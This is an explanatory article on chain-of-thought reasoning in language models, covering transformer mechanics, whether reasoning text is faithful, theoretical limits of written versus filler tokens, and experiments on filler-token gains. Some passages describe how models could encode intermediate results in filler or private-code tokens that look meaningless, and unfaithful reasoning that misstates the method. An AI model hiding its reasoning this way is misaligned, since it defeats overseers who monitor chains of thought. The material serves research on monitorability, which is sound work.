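# Chain-of-thought and unshown reasoning: does text before an answer improve it even when the text misdescribes the computation?

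## What a model computes and what it writes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, a program picks one piece and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer text. On many problems, the model gives the right answer more often when it first writes out some steps, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Nothing in the way the network produces text guarantees that a chain of thought records how the model found the answer, even though it reads like such a record. Writing the steps can improve the answer even if the model computes it in a different way from the one the steps describe.

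### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 100,000 or more. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes four operations that repeat until the response ends, after a small program called the tokeniser has cut the user's text into tokens. First, the network makes a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Second, a selection rule picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random according to the scores. Third, the software appends that token to the token history. Fourth, it decodes the token into characters for the screen. Later forward passes read the token history, not these characters.

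Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer gives each token position a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that at first encodes little more than which token is there. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in most large models. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, an attention step computes an addition *a*, a feed-forward step computes a further addition *m* from *h* + *a*, and the vector leaves the layer as *h* + *a* + *m*. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vectors and other intermediate values are called the model's activations.

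Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each position computes three shorter vectors from its own vector, called a query, a key and a value. It compares its query *q* with its own key and the key of every earlier position, and gives position *j* a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each key. It then sums the values using those weights, transforms the result once more, and adds it to the residual stream. Each layer does this many times in parallel.

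A position can't attend to later ones, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows. Software stores them in the KV cache, so each new token requires computation for only one new position, which uses the cached keys and values of all earlier positions.

Information can therefore pass from earlier positions to later ones through two channels. The KV cache has far more capacity because it holds long vectors for every layer and position, but each layer can read only what the layers below it have already computed, so the cache can't carry results from higher layers to lower ones. A written token conveys at most about 17 bits, since it is one choice among 100,000, but it re-enters the network at the bottom.

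Suppose a model is asked which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday. Dividing 100 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and two days after Tuesday is Thursday. If a 60-layer model doesn't finish computing the remainder until layer 40, only the last 20 layers can use it, at that position or at later ones. If the model writes "2", the next forward pass receives the number as input, so all 60 layers can use it.

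The two steps in this problem are serial, because counting on from Tuesday needs the remainder first. Parallel steps can run at the same time because none needs another's result, and a transformer runs many of them in every forward pass. Two serial steps fit easily into one pass, but several hundred may not. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude that any sufficiently long series of serial steps in a transformer has to pass through the written tokens at some point. They describe the chain of thought as working memory. Theorists have also derived formal limits on what a model can compute with and without a chain of thought.

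### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

The technique became widely known in 2022 through two papers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out similar steps for a new problem. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods changed only the text before the answer and left the network itself unchanged.

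Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward usually depends on the final answer. As Korbak and colleagues explain, training then treats the reasoning text much as it treats activations. No one grades the text directly, and it changes in whatever way leads to better-rewarded answers. When a user prompts an ordinary model for a chain of thought, by contrast, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. In both cases, the reward does not depend on whether the text describes the computation.

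OpenAI's o1 models brought the approach to market in September 2024. They also introduced what OpenAI called reasoning tokens, which customers paid for but could not see, as Willison noted at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes reasoning tokens as ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad. In gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, special marker tokens open an "analysis" channel and later a "final" channel, and a parser sends the text in each channel to a different place. A short line in the instructions at the top of the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the level of effort, and the model has been trained to respond to it. One program that runs DeepSeek's models switches reasoning off with a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model puts at the start of the model's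 reply. The program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning before any reasoning has begun.

Developers can no longer turn off reasoning in the strongest commercial models. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests to disable thinking, and every Claude model from version 4.6 on rejects a prefilled reply, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*. OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra returns an error if a developer sets its reasoning effort to "none". This makes it harder to measure what the reasoning adds, because outsiders cannot simply request the natural baseline, a no-CoT condition in which the model must answer at once with no reasoning text. The Claude models may still skip thinking on an easy question, but their training determines when they do.

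### Four things called reasoning

People use the word "reasoning" for a model's activations, the raw text of its chain of thought, the summary that a provider shows, and the explanation inside an answer. These are easy to confuse, but they differ in who can see them and in whether they could have influenced the answer.

A model can reason in its activations without writing the steps down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these models, calls this implicit reasoning, as opposed to explicit, written reasoning. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo can answer "the krone" straight away, although the question takes two steps. The survey cites experiments on such questions in which early layers identified the linking item (Norway in this example) and later layers used it to find the answer.

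The raw reasoning text is the sequence of tokens that the model itself writes before the answer. Later forward passes read it, so it can change the answer. Whether a person can read it too depends on the provider. The developer documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave this picture in late 2026, with OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covering the company's open models:

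| Provider | Model | Raw reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Withheld | On request; empty by default |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Withheld | On request |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Withheld | On request |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (open weights) | Readable in the "analysis" channel | Not needed |

Anthropic has not always withheld its models' reasoning text. According to an older Anthropic page, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. Anthropic's current models may refuse a request to reveal their internal reasoning in the visible reply.

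The model still uses reasoning text that is withheld from the reader. OpenAI says this text runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and it bills for all of them. The tokens also take up room in the model's context. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy with each response. Developers send it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Google does something similar. According to its *Gemini thinking*, the encrypted record is always present, but the readable summary may be empty.

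At Anthropic, a separate model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The summary therefore cannot have helped produce the answer, even though its place on the screen suggests a closer connection. It can also misreport the raw text, adding to any gap between that text and the activations.

The model writes the explanation inside its answer for the user. Anthropic's documentation includes an example where such an explanation appears next to a summary. The question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions with remainders 147, 21 and 0, and gives 21. The reply then explains the same algorithm step by step under a heading. Neither account is the text that the model wrote while it worked on the problem. A reasoning model usually writes the explanation after its raw text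 already contains the result, and the explanation may be tidier than the process that found it. If an ordinary model explains first and answers afterwards, the explanation is itself the chain of thought, and the model's later passes take it as input before they produce the answer.

"Unshown reasoning" can thus mean reasoning that the model never wrote, which exists only as activations, or reasoning that the model wrote and the provider withheld. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell them apart. The distinction matters when asking whether writing helps, because only written reasoning, withheld or not, goes back through the network as text.

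### Faithfulness and three separate claims

Reasoning text is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the answer, which Pan and colleagues describe as reflecting the model's actual decision-making. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. If a model writes that 100 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, and answers "Friday" because of it, the text is faithful even though the remainder is actually 2. A correct derivation can also be unfaithful, if something else determined the answer.

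No text could report everything a large model computes, because a single forward pass involves billions of multiplications. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete representation of the process behind an answer. A workable standard is whether the text reports the factors that made a difference to the answer. Suppose the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Thursday" to the weekday question. If the model would have answered differently without that remark, and its text presents the arithmetic as the whole reason, the text omits something that determined the answer. Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees, and testing it requires knowing how the model would have answered under other conditions, which a reader cannot learn from the text alone.

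Much confusion about chains of thought comes from treating three claims as one, though each can be true when another is false. The first is that text before the answer raises accuracy. The second is that the gain depends on what the text says, so different text of the same length would not help as much. The third is that the text is faithful, meaning that it describes the model's computation.

In the weekday problem, suppose the model writes, "I count forward week by week. Fourteen weeks make 98 days, which leaves 2, so the answer is Thursday," but it did no counting and had memorized from its training data that 100 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The text is then unfaithful, because it gives a false account of the method. The written "2" is still useful, because the forward pass that produces the weekday uses it to count forward from Tuesday.

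Text can also describe the computation accurately without improving the answer. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and writes "I recall that the capital of France is Paris" before it answers "Paris". The model did recall the answer, so the sentence is faithful, but the model would have given the same answer without it. A sample summary in OpenAI's documentation comes close to this. The summary for the same question is more than 70 words long, many of them about whether to add a hint of the city's charm, while the reply is a single short sentence.

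The claims also call for different experiments. Boman proposes taking a fixed problem and comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own reasoning, a correct text supplied by the experimenter, a text with one small error, and an irrelevant text of equal length. Comparing the direct answer with the answer that follows the model's own reasoning gives the uplift, the gain in accuracy over the same model and prompt without the added tokens. The faulty and irrelevant texts test whether content matters. None of the comparisons is enough to establish faithfulness. Changing the "2" in the weekday text to a "3" might well change the answer to Friday, which would show that the model uses the number but not that it counts weeks as the text describes.

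### Three routes by which text can help

Text before an answer can improve it in three ways. The first is feedback of results, in which the model writes down something it has worked out, and later forward passes take it in at the lowest layer and build on it. This depends on the content of the text, because a wrong intermediate result tends to spoil what follows. The second is extra positions. Each token between the question and the answer gives the network another column of vectors in which to compute, and the results can reach the answer through the KV cache whatever the token is. In principle, even filler tokens unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots, could help in this way. The third is conditioning, in which earlier text changes the answer by shifting the style, format or kind of task that the model continues with, without computing anything about the problem. For example, an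 opening line written like a careful textbook makes a careful continuation more likely. A single sentence can work in all three ways: "One hundred days are 14 weeks and 2 days" supplies the remainder, adds about ten positions, and marks the reply as worked arithmetic.

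## Why extra tokens can add computing power

A row of dots and a written chain of thought both give a transformer more positions to compute in. A written chain can also add sequential steps, each building on the result of the one before. This follows from how information moves through the network, and theorists have proved which problems each kind of text lets a transformer solve.

### The longest chain of steps

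In a model with 60 layers, a forward pass can perform at most 60 steps that each depend on the one before, counting one layer's work at one position as a step. This is because each layer uses only the output of lower layers, so a step that depends on another step's result must happen in a higher layer.

Now suppose an experimenter puts 100 dots between the question and the answer. The model gains 100 positions with 60 layers each, which adds 6,000 steps. But information moves up a layer whenever it moves from one dot to a later one, so it reaches the top after 60 layers. The longest chain is still 60 steps, no matter how many dots are added.

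If the model instead generates 100 tokens of its own, each token enters the next pass at the bottom, where another 60 steps can build on it. Generating 100 tokens takes 100 passes, and the answer takes one more, so a chain can have up to 101 × 60 = 6,060 steps. The total amount of computation is about the same as with the dots, but the generated tokens can make it deeper rather than only wider. This takes longer, because the model has to generate tokens one after another, whereas it can process 100 dots at once since they are all there from the start.

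The figure of 6,060 is a maximum, because a model may compute its answer in the first pass and then write 100 tokens that don't affect it.

A layer is a rough unit, since an attention step involves a longer series of operations than, say, rescaling a vector. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path from one readable token to the next. They call this count opaque serial depth. Adding up eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, they calculated a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Extra positions lengthen the path a little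 because attention has more terms to add up, but doubling the text raises this limit by only 20 steps, or less than 0.2%.

Networks themselves have not become much deeper. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth in open-weight models correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight CoT model exceeds 17,000 on their version of the measure. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have instead made computations longer by having models write more reasoning.

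However, a long chain of computation does not have to pass through readable text. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over a series of rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is at most 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between rounds, close to the 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If they can't, the bound rises to 608,016, even though the model does the same computation.

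### What one token can carry

The token that takes a result back to the bottom layer holds far fewer bits than the vectors inside the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Each token carries at most 17.2 bits, while each vector takes up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number, about 1,900 times as much.

Most tokens carry less than the maximum amount of information. A word the model would have written whatever the problem was carries no information about the problem.

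How restrictive the limit is depends on how much information the next step requires. Five objects can stand in a row in 120 orders. Recording one order takes 7 bits, so one token is enough. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so recording a position takes about 570 bits, or at least 34 tokens.

Dots that an experimenter fixes in advance carry no information, but filler that the model chooses can. If the model can write either a dot or a comma at each of 100 positions, each choice can carry one bit back to the bottom layer, so the row can hold 100 bits of intermediate results while looking like nonsense. Even a row of identical dots can carry information if the model decides when to stop. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write short sequences of reserved tokens that initially had no meaning. The models performed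 about as well as with an ordinary chain of thought while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Such sequences are a chain of thought written in a private code. To test the effect of extra positions alone, an experimenter has to use the same filler for every problem.

### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists study these differences by letting the input grow longer while keeping the number of layers fixed. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A quantity grows polynomially if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

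A complexity class is a set of problems that some kind of machine can solve within given limits. Five classes matter here, and each contains all the ones above it:

| Class | What solving a problem in it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Is there a 1 in this string of bits? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Is the number of 1s odd? |
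| NC¹ | A circuit of two-input gates whose depth grows with log *n* | Where do five objects end up after a list of swaps? |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only with log *n* | Is there a route between two points on a map of two-way streets? |
| P | A computer whose running time grows polynomially | What does this circuit output? |

Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long enough string has an odd number of 1s. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than the classes below it in the table, but nobody had proved this when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* surveyed the field in August 2026.

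According to that survey, essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The exact limit depends on how precisely the model stores numbers. Transformers with logarithmic precision stay within TC⁰. Their number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length, to about 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to give each position its own number. Real models use a constant number of bits and round after each operation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this confines them to AC⁰ when they answer without a chain of thought, so on long enough inputs they cannot determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

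### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain in computing power depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with input length, the model stays within L and gains little. Li and colleagues explain this intuitively for their own setting. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide enough parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. Each further token doubles the number of chains, so this soon becomes impossible as chains get longer.

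A transformer can imitate any finite automaton if the number of tokens it writes before answering grows in proportion to the length of the input. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input once, one symbol at a time, and changes state according to the symbol. The transformer writes one token for each state the automaton enters. In each pass, it takes the state it has just written, uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, and writes the new state.

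With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve them by imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what changed in one step of the machine. To read a location on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the most recent change there.

Li and colleagues similarly proved that *T* written tokens are enough for a model to imitate any circuit with *T* gates, even at constant precision. In each pass, the model looks up the next gate's two input bits, computes the gate's output, and writes it down. Writing the result back "resets the 'depth'" to zero, as they put it, so a model with a few layers can work through a circuit of any depth.

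In these constructions, the tokens must carry the right information, but people don't have to be able to understand them. The model could write "apple" for one state and "pear" for another, and the proofs would still hold as long as later passes used the same code. The added computing power therefore doesn't guarantee that the text describes the computation accurately.

### Tracking swaps among five objects

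A model might be asked for the final order of five objects in a row, ABCDE, after a list of swaps that each exchange the objects in two places. Swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB. The same three swaps in reverse order would give CEBDA, so the model can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs.

If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, each step needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction, however long the list is. Otherwise, it has to combine all the swaps in one forward pass. Li and colleagues proved that no fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. The proof relies on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into one about rearranging five objects, the smallest number for which the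 translation works. A fixed-depth model that could track the objects could therefore solve everything in NC¹.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the problem, with each item in the list rearranging all five objects. Models that wrote down the intermediate arrangements learned it well, while those that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one object out of five. One group of the immediate-answer models was also trained to predict the intermediate arrangements, but didn't receive its predictions as input when answering. This group failed too, so the extra information in training cannot explain why writing the steps helped.

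The theorem limits a real model less than it may seem to. Swaps can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as they stay in order. A model can therefore combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. A model with sixty layers could in principle handle very long lists this way without writing anything before its answer, although it may not learn such a method in training.

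Repeated squaring is harder to shorten. For example, starting with 3 and replacing each number with the remainder of its square after division by 77 gives 3, 9, 4, 16 and 25. When the divisor is the product of two large unknown primes, cryptographers assume that doing many computations at once can't speed this up much. Li and colleagues tested an easier version, with prime divisors below 1,000. Transformers still had difficulty learning it without written steps, but a single layer was enough to express the solution when the steps were written out.

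### What blank positions add

Adding polynomially many blank tokens cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that the blanks enlarge the circuit that imitates the transformer, but its size remains polynomial and its depth remains fixed.

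Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that blanks are also enough to reach all of TC⁰. They treat a problem as a logical statement about positions in the text, such as "there is a position *i* where every later position *j* holds the same token". With *k* variables and *n* positions, there are *n*ᵏ ways to fill in the variables, and the model uses one blank for each. Layer by layer, it works out whether larger parts of the statement are true, for all the blanks at once. A statement with three variables about a 100-token text needs a million blanks.

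*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives a proof that simulates circuits directly. It assigns one blank, called a pause token, to every gate and every wire. Two transformer layers then simulate one circuit layer. The first copies the gates' outputs along the wires, and the second combines them at the next gates. The result is again exactly TC⁰ with logarithmic precision, and it is exactly AC⁰ with constant precision.

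They also proved that, at constant precision, transformers with pause tokens can solve problems that transformers without them can't. Without pause tokens, a transformer can simulate only circuits up to some fixed polynomial size, and larger circuits can compute functions that smaller ones can't. In this proof, the weights can differ for each input length. If a single systematic procedure must produce the weights for all lengths, they could show a gain only for a fixed number of layers and with more than polynomially many pause tokens. They have no proof of a gain for logarithmic precision, because nobody knows how to prove strong enough limits on what TC⁰ circuits can compute.

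London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens cannot replace extra layers. For any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can solve more problems, even when both can use polynomially many pause tokens.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that results about blank tokens hold across different types of attention and model widths, as long as the model has enough memory at each position to tell the positions apart. Transformers without blanks are much harder to classify because small changes in the definitions alter what they can solve, so it is difficult to say exactly how much the blanks add.

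A model can gain depth without writing extra tokens by running the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped models can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations.

### Finding three numbers that sum to zero

Pfau and colleagues use a problem that suits blank tokens. The input is a list of items, each several digits long. The question is whether three different items add up to zero when each column of digits is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items meet this condition. Their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, so both sums end in 0.

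A list of four items has six pairs, so a model given six dots can use one for each pair. In one layer, attention brings the two items of each pair to its dot, where the model adds them. At the dot for 10 and 73, the sum is 83. In the next layer, the model searches the list for an item that would complete each sum to zero, and for 83 it finds 27. The answer position then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

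None of the pairs depends on another, so the model can check them all at the same time. A longer list needs more dots because it has more pairs (66 for twelve items, 4,950 for a hundred), but it doesn't need more layers. Written text could help too, but the model doesn't need to write down any of the sums.

Without dots, the model has to do all this work at the items' positions. Attention compares items in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of positions. Theorists therefore suspect, but have not proved, that transformers without extra tokens can't solve the problem for long lists. Pfau and colleagues discuss a rough estimate that a model with 10 million parameters might manage up to 10,000 items without dots. They consider this unrealistically high for a trained model, and their experiments with small transformers suggest the same.

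Blank tokens, such as dots, do not help in the same way when an early result determines what to do next. Suppose a person looks for three items whose first digits meet a condition, then checks the second digits of only those three. A model using this method can write down the three items and continue from them. If it can only write dots, it has to fit both stages into its fixed number of layers, or check every possible combination in parallel.

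### From theorems to trained models

These theorems are about what a transformer could do with ideal weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proofs of what written steps make possible do not show that a model can learn to use those steps. The proven limits do apply to trained models, because if no weights let a transformer solve a problem, training cannot make it do so.

In London and Kanade's own experiment, two-layer transformers with pause tokens learned a task that a model without them failed on longer strings. The task was to tell whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contained an odd number of 1s. When trained only on the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length. London and Kanade then added hints during training. They gave the models with pause tokens the answers to intermediate questions, such as whether the string had at least one 1 or at least two,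 and these models learned the task well. They gave a model without pause tokens different hints, suited to working from left to right, and its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

Pause tokens helped partly because they come after the whole string and can use information from all of it. In an ordinary transformer, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of the tenth bit can't use the eleventh. When London and Kanade let all positions attend to one another, accuracy without pause tokens stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Models with pause tokens still did better, which London and Kanade attribute to the extra workspace.

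Some of the conclusions also depend on unproved assumptions. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer with enough blanks could track the five objects without writing any steps. The case for written steps at constant precision is firmer because it needs no assumption about how the larger complexity classes relate. At that precision, a model can't determine whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s unless it can write intermediate steps, such as whether the count is odd after each bit.

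The proofs also simplify the network. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention that weights the best matches equally and ignores everything else. In their work on chains of thought, they also change how the network rescales its vectors and prevent each position from attending to itself. Theorists regard these changes as modest, but standard models do not include all of them.

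Ordinary training gives models more practice with written steps than with blanks. Worked solutions in books and on the web mostly build each line on earlier ones, and a model can imitate them directly. To use blanks, it would have to learn to split the same problem into independent parts, which such solutions rarely show.

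## Do meaningless filler tokens improve answers?

Researchers test whether trained models benefit from filler tokens by putting the same filler before every answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and comparing the models' accuracy with their accuracy when they answer immediately. Models from 2023 did not improve with filler. Many later models do, often by 5 to 12 percentage points on arithmetic and mathematics, but the effect depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt.

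### The first tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that filler tokens did not raise the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on any of eight multiple-choice tests. The model first wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences. The researchers then replaced this reasoning with filler tokens, each a space followed by three full stops, and varied their number from zero to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy fell slightly with longer filler on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because rows of dots were unlike the model's training data.

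Most of these tests, however, left little room for a gain. The model's own written reasoning added less than 5 points on six of them and lowered the score by almost 5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text. The informative case is AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots had no effect. Extra positions alone therefore cannot explain why reasoning helped this model with algebra.

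In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models produce unrelated text, such as "a b c d e", before they solved a problem. This did not improve the answers of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau and colleagues then showed in 2024 that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million examples of their problem about three numbers that sum to zero. The model learned the task with or without dots when the lists had six items. When the lists had twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to chance, despite five times as many passes through the training data.

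Their other task was to count the pairs of numbers that sum to zero in a disguised list. One of ten sets of random offsets shifts every digit, and only the last token of the input identifies which set, so the model cannot undo the shift while it reads the numbers. The filler repeated the disguised numbers with dots between them. Accuracy was 78.7% without extra tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought that wrote out the true numbers. Always giving the most common count would have scored 63%.

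The small model learned to use dots on the three-number problem only with suitable training data. In the successful runs, half of the training examples contained a chain of thought that listed the sums of all the pairs. The model could learn from these to compute the same sums in parallel at the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used the more usual chains of thought, in which later steps depend on earlier results, accuracy with dots was no higher than without extra tokens in eight of nine training runs. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but left open whether larger ones would.

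### Gains in recent models

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (December 2025) found that some models already benefited from filler tokens. The prompts contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number, with no reasoning. The filler was a line after the problem that counted from 1 to some number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt prefilled the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for a chain of thought.

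On 907 mostly easy problems from mathematics competitions, counting to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. On computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. On the competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% when the model counted to 30 to 51.5% when it counted to 1,000, but was 50.2% when it counted to 3,000.

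Giving Opus 4.5 five copies of a competition problem also raised its score to 51.2%, almost exactly as much as counting did. Copies contain no new information, but they are not meaningless, and they helped weaker models more reliably than counting did. On the competition problems, for example, Qwen3-235B gained 4 points from copies and about 1 point from counting, and the 1-point gain could be chance.

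Claude 3 Opus, which was released before this effect was discovered, gained almost 3 points from repeated problems, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from repeated problems or counting. The early null results therefore seem to have been correct for the models they covered. Among recent models, GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7 points on the competition problems but lowered it from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic. Ten copies of the arithmetic problem raised its score to 68.3%, so the longer prompt cannot have caused the fall.

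Both datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helped with anything else. In January 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a test on questions that combine two or three facts. Filler that counted to 300 also greatly improved the most capable models' answers to these questions.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, extended the tests to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their prompts gave the question, then the filler, then "Answer:", and included five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The table shows approximate percentage accuracy without and with filler.

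| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | See below | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

For the first task, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model gave correctly at least three times out of four when asked directly, so most failures were not due to missing knowledge.

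In the system-of-equations task, the prompt contains everything the model needs. One problem defines bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, along with some irrelevant variables, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. Starting from 50, the model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and then 129. Each step depends on the one before, but four steps can fit into a single forward pass of a 60-layer network, so the theorems about blank tokens do not rule out a gain. Kimi K2 was given a slightly easier version because the original was too hard for it.

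Counting filler gave DeepSeek V3 a small net gain on sums of two facts, but it changed more answers than the net gain shows. Of 1,500 answers, 135 changed from wrong to right, and a smaller number changed from right to wrong.

A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, on the system of equations. In 71% of 1,300 attempts, it followed the required format without reasoning in words. Accuracy on those attempts was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after 25 counting tokens. The researchers excluded replies with the wrong number of dots, so the model could not have stored an intermediate result in the number of dots. The gain is unlikely to come from leaving out attempts at harder problems, because the same model's accuracy rose from 31% to 46% when the experimenters supplied the filler.

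The widest comparison, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with filler, and the change in percentage points. An asterisk marks models whose results are less reliable because they do not accept a prefilled reply.

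| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 (+30.0) | 65.7 → 72.8 (+7.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 (+11.2) | 71.8 → 81.8 (+10.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 (+10.7) | 96.0 → 97.0 (+1.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 (+8.7) | 61.0 → 65.8 (+4.8) |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 (+3.0) | 33.2 → 30.9 (−2.3) |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 (+0.1) | 98.5 → 100.0 (+1.5) |
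| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 (−1.8) | 70.6 → 77.9 (+7.3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 (+0.6) | 77.0 → 82.7 (+5.7) |
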